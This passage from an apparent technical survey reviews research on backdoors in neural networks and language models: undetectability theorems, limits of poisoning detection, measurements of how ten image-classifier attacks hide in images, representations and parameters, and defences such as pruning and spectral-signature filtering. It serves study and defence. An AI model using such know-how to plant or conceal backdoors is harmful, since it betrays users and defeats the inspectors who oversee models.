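*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extends white-box undetectability to any training procedure, if the developer obfuscates the model afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The theorem assumes one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation, and the version for language models also assumes a way of hiding messages in text. Honest developers would have to obfuscate their models too, because the theorem compares one obfuscated model with another. The method is currently much too slow for practical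 use.

### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

An inspector with unlimited computing power could defeat the backdoors in those theorems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that holds even against that inspector. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the models that an honest trainer might produce and those that the attacker might produce are at distance $\epsilon$, then any test flags backdoored models at most $\epsilon$ more often than honest ones. The two kinds of model can't differ in accuracy by more than $\epsilon$ on average either. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that

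$$
\epsilon=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)
$$

where the network's first layer turns $n$ input numbers into $m$, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the layer would have to compress its input a hundredfold to bring $\epsilon$ down to about 0.1.

The theorem covers deep networks, but only under three conditions. The first layer must compress its input using random weights that are never trained. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Most image classifiers and language models train their first layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

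The backdoor is also weaker than the ones described so far. It lets the attacker take any input and find a different one that gets nearly the same output, which might help disguise something as harmless, but it doesn't let the attacker choose a wrong answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find such pairs without the backdoor. An inspector with unlimited time could find some by brute force, but networks of this type without the backdoor contain them too, so finding one wouldn't show that a network had been backdoored.

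Goldwasser and colleagues didn't prove that their white-box backdoors give the attacker an advantage over an outsider who lacks the secret key. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the lattice-based version, such an outsider can efficiently find even stronger manipulations, so the attacker doesn't gain much from the backdoor even though an inspector can't detect it.

### The 2026 extension to modern image networks

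Choudhary and colleagues set out to prove undetectability for pre-trained networks that people use, specifically convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, the two main types of image classifier. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient inspector who has the weights can tell their backdoored network from a clean reference, which is a copy of the original network with random noise added to some of its weights. The proof also assumes that the original classifies images by a wide enough margin that the noise doesn't change any answers.

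Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training doesn't produce such noisy copies. The objection is fair because a buyer wants to know whether the suspect model differs from a normally trained one. A buyer with the original weights could tell that someone had changed them, but not whether the change included a backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues also report that clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 points, so a buyer who knew the original model's score could sometimes have become suspicious from a clean test alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is asymptotic. An inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

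Eggen and colleagues backdoored the same two types of network with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They show that detecting their backdoor amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, which they conjecture, but have not proved, is intractable in practice. A better understanding of how trained weights are distributed could prove them wrong.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

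Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a different attacker, who can only poison the training data. Half the time, the attacker replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples, and otherwise leaves them alone. A standard procedure then trains the model. A detector with the model's weights and some extra clean examples has to decide whether the training data was poisoned, and random guessing would be wrong half the time.

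Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean examples and $P_b$ that of poisoned ones. Even a detector that also has the training data, and knows both distributions exactly, is wrong with probability at least

$$
\frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)
$$

where TV is total variation distance. Since $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate, $\gamma N$ is the expected number of poisoned examples. With 250 of them and a distance of 0.001, the detector is wrong at least 37.5% of the time. If poisoned examples look nothing like clean ones, the distance is close to 1, the expression is negative, and the bound rules nothing out. Examples that combine a rare phrase with a wrong answer are usually of this kind.

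The main theorem covers universal detectors, which must work for every clean distribution and every attack. Pichler and colleagues require the clean and poisoned distributions to be far apart, which should make detection easy, but allow them to overlap slightly. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, no universal detector does better than guessing, even when given the whole training set and the clean distribution.

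When the number of possible examples is finite, a universal detector needs a minimum amount of training data. For an error rate of 10% and a distance of at least 0.999, Pichler and colleagues calculate that it needs about 10 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. The minimum is at least a billion for Adult, a table of census records, and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. They also prove that a universal detector exists if the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible examples. In practice, this only helps with very small tables.

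The theorem means that for every detector, some combination of data and attack defeats it. This is much weaker than the claim that some attack defeats every detector. The theorem also doesn't require the poisoned data to produce a working backdoor, so some of the cases that defeat a detector may be harmless. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data.

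### Learnability and VC dimension

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives at a running model. The attacker changes a function's behaviour on the trisger while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. This assumption makes defence possible, but it is a limitation because actual attackers can choose their trigger.

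With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can succeed depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have a VC dimension of 3. Three points that aren't in a row can be labelled in eight ways, and some line produces each of them, but no set of four points allows all 16 labellings.

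Khilar gives the defender's best possible confidence as

$$
\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs on which the attacker's function differs from the original, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". In this setting a rarer trigger helps the defender, the opposite of what happens in a clean test. Functions from a class with a low VC dimension are too rigid to misbehave on one random input without also misbehaving on many others. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender almost always succeeds. But neural networks typically have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of parameters. With hundreds of millions of parameters, the product is in the hundreds, and the formula guarantees nothing better than a guess.

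Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with limited computing power. They use PAC learnability, under which a class of functions is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm, given a moderate number of labelled examples, can nearly always find a function that is right on almost all new inputs. Any efficiently learnable class can also be efficiently defended. The reverse is false, because decision trees of moderate size are easier to defend than to learn. If strong obfuscation exists, efficient defence is impossible for circuits of moderate size, which can compute almost anything a practical program can.

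### Kaneko's argument about backdoors learned from data

In the proofs of white-box undetectability, the attacker changes the weights directly or controls the random numbers behind them. The model may still go through some ordinary training, but it doesn't learn the backdoor from examples. The attacker who made the Quartz ledger model instead trained it on poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a backdoor made this way can't have the same kind of cryptographic protection.

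| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the inspector or defender has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Direct change to the model | Outputs on any input | No efficient detection |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | No efficient detection |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Change to the model before obfuscation | Weights | No efficient detection |
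| Choudhary and colleagues | Direct change to the weights | Weights | No efficient way to tell it from a noisy clean copy |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers for an untrained first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | Almost no detection |
| Christiano and colleagues | Direct choice of the function | The function and an incoming input | Depends on VC dimension or learnability |
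| Pichler and colleagues | Poisoned training data | Weights and clean examples | No detector works for all data and attacks |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned training data | Weights and labelled examples of the trigger | Defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

In Kaneko's argument, $V$ is the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. The attacker labels training examples according to $V$, and those labels are the model's only information about it. If the backdoor works, the trained model produces the payload on nearly all new triggered inputs and on few others, so training a model on those examples and then checking for the payload is a way to learn $V$. A defender with equally many labelled examples can do the same. If no efficient algorithm can learn $V$, then efficient training on poisoned data can't install it either. Keeping a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because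 the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

The reconstructed rule is wrong on a share of inputs no larger than

$$
\varepsilon_1\Pr[V=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V=0]\;\le\;\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)
$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails and $\varepsilon_0$ is the false trigger rate. A backdoor with 98% attack success and a false trigger rate of 1% can thus be reconstructed with an error of at most 2%. The better the backdoor works, the more accurately a defender can copy its rule.

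A defender doesn't have to copy the attacker's training procedure. Suppose the defender has an efficient learning algorithm for some class of functions that contains $V$ and has VC dimension $d$. To get the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$
m=O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)
$$

labelled examples. For a large language model $d$ is so big that this number is of little practical use, and the comparison with the attacker's own examples is more informative.

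Kaneko tested the argument by fine-tuning four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two trigger rules, one easy to learn and one designed to be hard. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. Both sets of models performed at chance on the hard rule, even though the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. The attacker's and defender's models also did about equally well on three backdoor attacks from earlier research.

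The theorem's weak point is that it needs labelled examples. Somebody who has just downloaded a model doesn't have any, and getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko acknowledges this and says the theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't conflict with the theorem of Pichler and colleagues, because that one is about a detector with no examples of the attack it is looking for.

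In one experiment, Kaneko had the defender collect labels by running an existing trigger-search method on the backdoored model. When the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings it took more examples, and with ten it mostly failed. Kaneko also gave the search the exact payload, which a real defender would rarely have.

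Khilar describes the weight statistic that picked out "ledger" as an empirical example of Kaneko's claim. But the theorem doesn't predict that result, because Khilar's auditor had no labelled examples of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues had suspected that poisoned training data would leave detectable traces, but neither they nor Kaneko proved that it always does.

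## Experiments that compare several measures of stealth

Theory doesn't settle how large a trace ordinary backdoors leave, so researchers have tried to measure it. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers, measuring the traces they left in the images, in the models' representations and in the parameters. They found that an attack that leaves a small trace in one of these places usually doesn't leave a small one in the others.

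The experiments used four datasets of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (10 classes, with slightly larger pictures). They included three kinds of network, but the main analysis covers only ResNet18, a common convolutional network, because it was the only one tested with all ten attacks. Nine of the attacks were run at two poisoning rates on each dataset, which gives 72 configurations. The tenth, DFBA, edits the weights of a finished model and so has no poisoning rate. It adds one configuration per dataset, for a total of 76.

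The table below shows the average footprint of each attack as a percentile among the attacks on the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Images | Representations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Training data | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Training data | Faint overlaid picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Training process | Slight warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
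| BppAttack | Training process | Coarser colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Training data | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Training data | Faint overlaid picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Training data | Computed pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training process | Computed pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training process | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
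| DFBA | Finished model | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack changes the images least but leaves a larger footprint inside the model than most of the other attacks. Adap-Patch has the smallest footprint in the representations, and Grond has the smallest in the parameters. Both are mid-range for how much they change the images. The percentiles only compare these attacks with one another, so a low percentile doesn't mean that a backdoor would be hard to find. Grond has the best overall balance, with a worst score of 0.42. Two of the study's four authors helped design Grond, so it would be good for another group to repeat this result.

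### Measures on images and representations

The simplest measures compare an image $x$ with its triggered version $x'$. If $d_i$ is the change in pixel value $i$, then

$$
\ell_1=\sum_i |d_i|,\qquad \ell_2=\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2},\qquad \ell_\infty=\max_i |d_i|
$$

Three common measures of how much a trigger changes an image are the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the total change across pixels, the $\ell_2$ norm, which gives more weight to large changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the single largest change. They can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. On CIFAR-100, $\ell_1$ is 13.3 for BadNets and 24.3 for BppAttack, because the BadNets patch alters few pixels and BppAttack alters nearly all of them. But the largest change to any pixel is 0.839 for BadNets and only 0.0196 for BppAttack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tajalli and colleagues therefore add measures meant to be closer to human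 vision, such as LPIPS, which compares how a separate pretrained network represents the images with and without the trigger.

The result also depends on whether the researcher measures training images or test images. Adap-Patch uses a weaker trigger in training, so its $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10 is 2.06 for a defender who screens the training set and 6.77 for one who screens incoming images.

The measures on representations use the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. For the silhouette score, the researchers first compress the representations to two dimensions with a method called t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They then treat the clean and the poisoned training images as two groups. Let $a$ be a point's average distance to the other points in its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other group. The score for that point is

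$$
s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}
$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all points. A value near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a value near 0 means that they overlap.

The second measure on representations is a distance from Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*. It is a form of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to turn into another. For two lists of $N$ ordinary numbers this is easy to compute. Sort both lists, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and take the root mean square of the gaps:

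$$
W(u,v)=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\right)^2}
$$

A representation in ResNet18 has 512 numbers, so it first has to be reduced to one. The usual sliced-Wasserstein distance does this by projecting the representations onto thousands of random directions and averaging. Doan and colleagues instead use one direction per class, taken from the weights $w_c$ with which the output layer computes the score for class $c$. With $C$ classes, and with $Z$ and $Z'$ as the representations of the clean and the triggered images, the distance is

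$$
\text{DSWD}=\sqrt{\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}W\!\left(Z w_c,\;Z' w_c\right)^2}
$$

These directions determine the model's answer, so the distance captures shifts that affect the prediction. A backdoor that sends images of every class to a single class almost inevitably shifts them along these directions.

### Measures on parameters

The measures on parameters come from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. Each layer of a convolutional network consists of channels, and each channel responds to some learned pattern in the image. If $F_k(x)$ is the output of channel $k$, its trigger-activated change is the average amount by which the trigger alters that output over a set of images $D$:

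$$
\text{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\|F_k(x)-F_k(x')\right\|_2
$$

A channel with a very high value is probably part of the backdoor. But computing this value requires the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only the weights.

They used the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. Their reasoning is that a small trigger has to cause a large change, so the channels that detect it should be unusually sensitive. The exact constant is hard to compute, but for channel $k$ in layer $l$ it is at most

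$$
\text{UCLC}_k^{(l)}=\left\|w_k^{(l)}\right\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\!\left(W^{(i)}\right)
$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any input. In a model with a BadNets backdoor, the channels that reacted most to the trigger usually had abnormally high bounds as well.

The bound may be far above the true sensitivity, because it assumes that one input stretches every layer as much as possible. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors by adding noise to a network's neurons, also criticizes Zheng and colleagues for not properly explaining how the constants of single channels relate to the constant of the whole network. A channel can also be sensitive because it detects something useful, such as the edge of a wheel.

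Tajalli and colleagues describe the bound as an estimate of how much a channel influences the model's output. The formula doesn't support this very well, because it includes only the weights between the image and the channel, not those between the channel and the output. It is safer to read the bound as a limit on how strongly the input can affect the channel.

### Two additional diagnostics

Tajalli and colleagues added two measures of their own for cases that the existing ones handle badly. WaNet's poisoned images split into subgroups by their original class, so horses with the trigger and ships with the trigger form separate clumps. The silhouette score treats all of them as one group, which can give a misleading picture of how well they blend in. The Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index (CDBI) instead compares each clump with the clean images of the attacker's target class. Let $B$ be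 those clean images, $P_p$ the poisoned images that came from class $p$, and $K$ the number of such classes. Then

$$
\text{CDBI}=\frac1K\sum_{p}\frac{S(B)+S(P_p)}{M(B,P_p)}
$$

where $S$ is a group's average distance from its own centre and $M$ is the distance between the two centres. Wide groups with nearby centres overlap, so a high CDBI means a small footprint. On the whole, CDBI ranks attacks much as the silhouette score does, with a correlation of 0.78 within datasets. It also depends on the compression to two dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.52 with one computed on the uncompressed representations, so it is hard to say which of the two better describes the model.

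The TAC–UCLC Product (TUP) looks for channels that react to the trigger and also have a high Lipschitz bound. For channel $j$ it is

$$
\text{TUP}_j=\frac{\text{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\text{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}}\cdot\text{UCLC}_j
$$

where the lower term comes from a clean model trained on the same data. A large patch would change the activations of any network, and dividing by the clean model's reaction is supposed to correct for that. The reported figure is the average over the channels of the last convolutional layer.

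### Three models with almost the same clean accuracy

The following table gives results for one clean and five backdoored models on CIFAR-10. The image change is the change the trigger makes to an image at test time. DFBA has no silhouette score because it uses no poisoned training images.

| Model and poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Image change ($\ell_2$) | Silhouette score | DSWD | Channel Lipschitz bound | Trigger-activated change |
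|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7% | – | – | – | – | 6.09 | – |
| BadNets, 5% | 94.5% | 100% | 2.84 | 0.507 | 2.01 | 6.59 | 3.90 |
| BppAttack, 5% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 0.525 | 0.500 | 1.91 | 9.42 | 8.50 |
| Adap-Patch, 0.3% | 94.5% | 92.2% | 6.77 | 0.050 | 1.91 | 9.91 | 3.94 |
| Grond, 5% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 1.62 | 0.435 | 1.82 | 3.60 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | 94.3% | 100% | 2.99 | – | 15.2 | 17.8 | 413 |

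The clean model and the DFBA model differ by 0.4 points of clean accuracy, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. If the two scores are independent, this is about 1.2 standard errors, and retraining the same model with a new seed can change its accuracy by nearly as much. A tester who measured only clean accuracy would therefore have no reason to reject the DFBA model. But its highest channel Lipschitz bound is 17.8, almost three times the clean model's 6.09, and anyone with both models' weights can calculate these bounds. The DFBA model's bound is so much higher because DFBA puts the backdoor into a single channel in each layer.

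Inspectors can't reliably detect backdoors by rejecting models with a high bound. Grond has exactly the same clean accuracy as the clean model and a bound of 3.60, well below the clean model's, but its backdoor works on 92.9% of triggered images. An inspector who relied on the bound would accept Grond more readily than the model with no backdoor.

A bound that is too low could itself be suspicious. Across 15 training runs, Grond's bound was always between 3.44 and 4.60. But the study gives the bound of only one clean ResNet18 per dataset, so we can't tell how often clean models score that low. On Tiny-ImageNet, Grond's 4.33 is close to the clean model's 4.19. On CIFAR-10, eight of the 19 backdoored ResNet18 models are hard to pick out because their bounds are within 17% of the clean model's, which is about as much as the bound varies when researchers retrain a model with a different seed.

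TUP, the measure designed to improve on the bound, fails to detect DFBA, giving it a score of 10.2 compared with 16.2 for the BadNets model in the table. TUP averages over every channel in the last convolutional layer, so one extreme channel has little effect on the score. The two measures of representations, silhouette score and DSWD, can also give conflicting results. Adap-Patch has a tenth of BppAttack's silhouette score but the same DSWD.

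### How often the measures agree

To find out how general these disagreements are, Tajalli and colleagues ranked all 76 configurations by every measure, orienting each measure so that a larger value means a larger footprint. They then computed Spearman correlations between the rankings and averaged them for each pair of groups. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the configurations in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

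| Measures compared | Average within datasets | All datasets together | 95% interval for all datasets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with images | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Representations with representations | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Images with representations | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Images with parameters | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
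| Representations with parameters | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The correlations within datasets are the better guide, because the size of a network's activations differs a lot from one dataset to another. How much a trigger changes the image is almost uncorrelated (−0.09) with how much triggered images stand out in the representations. Footprints in the representations and the parameters often go together (+0.42), but not reliably enough for a researcher to measure one and assume the other.

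The correlation of −0.28 is weak evidence that attacks with fainter triggers leave larger traces in the parameters. The 76 configurations come from only ten attacks, and those that share an attack also share its trigger and code. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole attacks to get their intervals, and the interval for this correlation includes zero. A trade-off is still plausible, because if the trigger barely changes the image, the network has to amplify that small change a great deal to reach a different answer.

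One pair of measures, $\ell_1$ and TUP, does show a clear trade-off. The interval for their correlation runs from −0.80 to −0.47. Part of this correlation may come from how TUP is defined. TUP divides by the clean model's reaction to the trigger, which is larger for larger triggers. If the backdoored model's reaction grows proportionally less, TUP falls as the trigger gets bigger, whatever the backdoor is like.

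There is stronger evidence that measures of the same kind agree more than measures of different kinds do. The average difference in agreement is 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. Some of the measures are closely related, which inflates the agreement within each group. When Tajalli and colleagues left out three measures derived from others, the difference fell to 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52.

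Tajalli and colleagues also compared the Lipschitz bound with the trigger-activated change across whole models and found almost no correlation (+0.05 across all datasets), so the bound is a poor guide to which model responds most strongly to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation, but they compared the channels inside one backdoored model, where the bound helps to locate those that respond to the trigger.

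### Backdoors that look hidden because they failed

Training sometimes fails to plant a backdoor. The network then treats an image with the trigger like any other image, so the representations of triggered images don't form a separate group and no channel reacts strongly to the trigger. Most of the measures therefore show a tiny footprint, which a careless reader could mistake for excellent stealth.

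On Imagenette, for example, BppAttack with a poisoning rate of 5% had an attack success rate of 73.6%, a trigger-activated change of 59.2 and a DSWD of 1.34. At 0.3%, the backdoor worked on only 1% of triggered images, and the latter two measures dropped to 0.394 and 0.040. The trigger was the same in both cases, and clean accuracy was about the same, at 88.9% and 88.3%. A researcher could not tell from clean accuracy or those two measures that the second attack had failed.

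Tajalli and colleagues repeated their analysis twice, first excluding the 15 of 76 configurations with attack success below 60%, then the 25 below 80%. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in images, Adap-Patch in representations and Grond in parameters. With the 60% filter, the correlation between representations and parameters across all datasets fell from +0.35 to +0.29. Some of the original agreement had therefore come from failed backdoors, which score low on both. The correlation between images and parameters went from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed attacks don't explain why those measures disagree.

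The stricter filter left only one of eight configurations for each of two winners, Adap-Patch and Grond. The researchers trained each attack 14 more times, with different seeds and target classes. Every Grond run and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs had an attack success rate of at least 80%. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score than any of 28 models with other backdoors, and Grond had a lower Lipschitz bound, so a lucky training run does not explain these scores. But the 28 models cover only BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, and the winners overlapped with them on DSWD and trigger-activated change.

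Filtering by attack success rate also can't fully separate stealth from weakness, because some backdoors work only part of the time. WaNet's attack success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% over five seeds, so all five runs would pass the 60% filter. The two weakest runs had TUP scores of 5.5 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 for the others. Across the study, backdoors that worked nearly every time tended to leave larger traces in representations and parameters than those that worked less often. A fair comparison would need attacks with similar success rates.

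### What happens when defenders work on the parameters

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with two of the same authors, examined 12 attacks and 17 defences. Many of the attacks had been designed to be inconspicuous in images or representations. The researchers concluded that such attacks are still exposed in the parameters.

The main comparison tested the 12 attacks against nine defences that try to repair a model. Four prune the network, switching off the channels or neurons most likely to carry the backdoor, and five fine-tune it. On CIFAR-10, each attack fell below 60% success against at least one defence. The attacks with the least visible triggers did particularly badly. After pruning, average attack success was 2.6% for WaNet and 7.4% for BppAttack, but 34% for BadNets, which uses a visible patch, and 40% for Blend.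 Xu and colleagues suspect that an attack that hardly changes the pixels has to rely on more influential features inside the network. This fits Tajalli and colleagues' negative correlation, but the two results are only partly independent because eight of the 12 attacks appear in both studies.

To see why the repairs worked, the researchers plotted the trigger-activated change of 512 channels for each attack. In the backdoored models, a few channels reacted far more strongly than the rest. Switching off the most reactive channels removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy high for the ten attacks on which they tried it. A real defender couldn't do this, because finding those channels requires the trigger.

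However, one of the pruning methods, by Zheng and colleagues, needs neither the trigger nor any data. It removes the channels whose bound is unusually high for their layer. This cut attack success to below 10% for nine of the 12 attacks, while clean accuracy fell by up to 4.8 points. Of the other three attacks, BadNets still worked on 49% of triggered images, and Narcissus and Adap-Blend on nearly all of them.

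Users can try to remove backdoors without detecting them, by pruning or fine-tuning every model they download. A backdoor that stands out in a model's parameters may still survive this. In the study by Tajalli and colleagues, DFBA had by far the most conspicuous parameters, but two of the five fine-tuning methods left its attack success at 100%.

The best repair on CIFAR-10 was a kind of fine-tuning that favours solutions where the loss has low curvature. It brought the success rates of all 12 attacks below 24%. Xu and colleagues also tested eight attacks on a set of 200 ImageNet classes with a different network, and three of them kept a success rate above 75% after the same fine-tuning. One of those three, AdvDoor, also stayed above 60% against the other two defences tested there. The finding that every attack fails against some defence therefore holds for CIFAR-10 and those nine methods,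 but may not hold for larger models.

Tajalli and colleagues ran a similar check with ten defences on two datasets. After adjusting for the dataset and for how well each attack initially worked, they found that measures of the traces an attack left were most closely related to the results of defences that examine the same part of the system. For example, measures of representations were most informative about detectors such as spectral signatures, which search for outlying representations, but no measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

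### What a study of stealth should report

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates an attack report the following:

- what the attacker can control, the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate;
- for images, a measure of pixel changes and, if possible, one of perceived changes;
- for representations, a measure of how far clean and triggered inputs separate overall, plus one such as CDBI if the triggered inputs might split up by class;
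- for parameters, if the weights are available, both how strongly channels respond to the trigger and how influential they are.

The researchers recommend that a paper claiming stealth in general include at least one measure from each of the three places, and that a paper making a narrower claim name the place the claim refers to. They also advise against combining the results into a single score. In their study, removing weak attacks changed the combined rankings more than the separate rankings.

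The template would have prevented much of the confusion in the literature, but it omits two things that matter for clean tests. It doesn't require several clean models, which are needed to tell whether a bound of 7 or 8 is unusual. It also doesn't require the false trigger rate, so a backdoor that ordinary users often set off by accident could do well on every item.

The study by Tajalli and colleagues is also hard to apply outside image classification. The Lipschitz bound and the trigger-activated change are defined for the channels of convolutional networks, and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, don't have such channels. The study included a small image transformer but reports no parameter measures for it. The transformer's ranking of the attacks on representation measures had a correlation of only 0.35 with ResNet18's, compared with 0.73 between the two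 convolutional networks. Some of that difference comes from failed attacks in the transformer, where WaNet worked on 22% of triggered images and BppAttack on 3%. The study doesn't show how large a footprint a backdoor leaves in a language model.

The Lipschitz bound is the only measure in the study that someone who has just downloaded a model could compute, since all the others need the trigger or the poisoned training images. It is also one of the least stable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with five different seeds, the bound's rankings of them were practically unrelated from one run to the next, with an average correlation of −0.07.

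## Looking for the backdoor in internal representations

Tests on clean inputs fail mainly because those inputs don't contain the trigger. A developer who trains a model on poisoned data from outside already has inputs that do, and needs to find them among thousands of clean ones. Reading the data may not help, since a trigger can be a single pixel or an ordinary-looking line of code. But a model that has learned the backdoor has to compute something different when the trigger is present, and this difference may show in its representations.

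### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this idea to build a filter for training data. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and then goes through the classes one at a time:

1. Collect the representation $R(x_i)$ of every training example that has the class's label.
2. Subtract the average representation $\bar R$ from each of them.
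3. Find the top singular direction $v$, the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain the model from scratch on what is left.

The score in step 4 is

$$
\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2
$$

The developer also has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and then removes 1.5 times that many from each class.

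Suppose a class has ten examples and each representation consists of only two numbers. Four clean examples are at (0, 1), four more are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (4, 0). The average is (0.8, 0), so after centring the clean points are at (−0.8, ±1) and the poisoned ones at (3.2, 0). The points vary most along the horizontal axis. Each clean point scores 0.8² = 0.64 and each poisoned point scores 3.2² = 10.24, so the two poisoned examples rank highest.

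If the attack leaves a smaller trace and the poisoned pair is at (1, 0), the result is very different.

| | Poisoned pair at (4, 0) | Poisoned pair at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten points | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Sum of squares along the horizontal axis | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| Sum of squares along the vertical axis | 8 | 8 |
| Top direction | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Score of each clean point | 0.64 | 1 |
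| Score of each poisoned point | 10.24 | 0 |

The variation among the clean points is now larger than the variation the poison adds, so the top direction changes to the vertical axis. A developer who removes the three highest-scoring examples discards three clean ones and keeps both poisoned ones. The second-best direction would have separated the groups, with scores of 0.64 for the poisoned points and 0.04 for the clean ones. But adding the scores from both directions would again rank the clean points higher, at 1.04 against 0.64.

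The toy case also shows why rare poison is harder to find. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $a$ the distance between the poisoned group and the centre of the clean one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the clean points in the direction where they vary most. In this simple layout, the top direction points towards the poison only if

$$
a>\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}
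$$

The distance has to exceed about 2.24 standard deviations if two points in ten are poisoned, 4.5 if 5% of the class is poisoned, and ten if 1% is.

Tran and colleagues prove more generally that the filter can separate the two groups if neither has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the toy case it would require a squared distance of 30, but the filter works at 16.

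### Results on photographs

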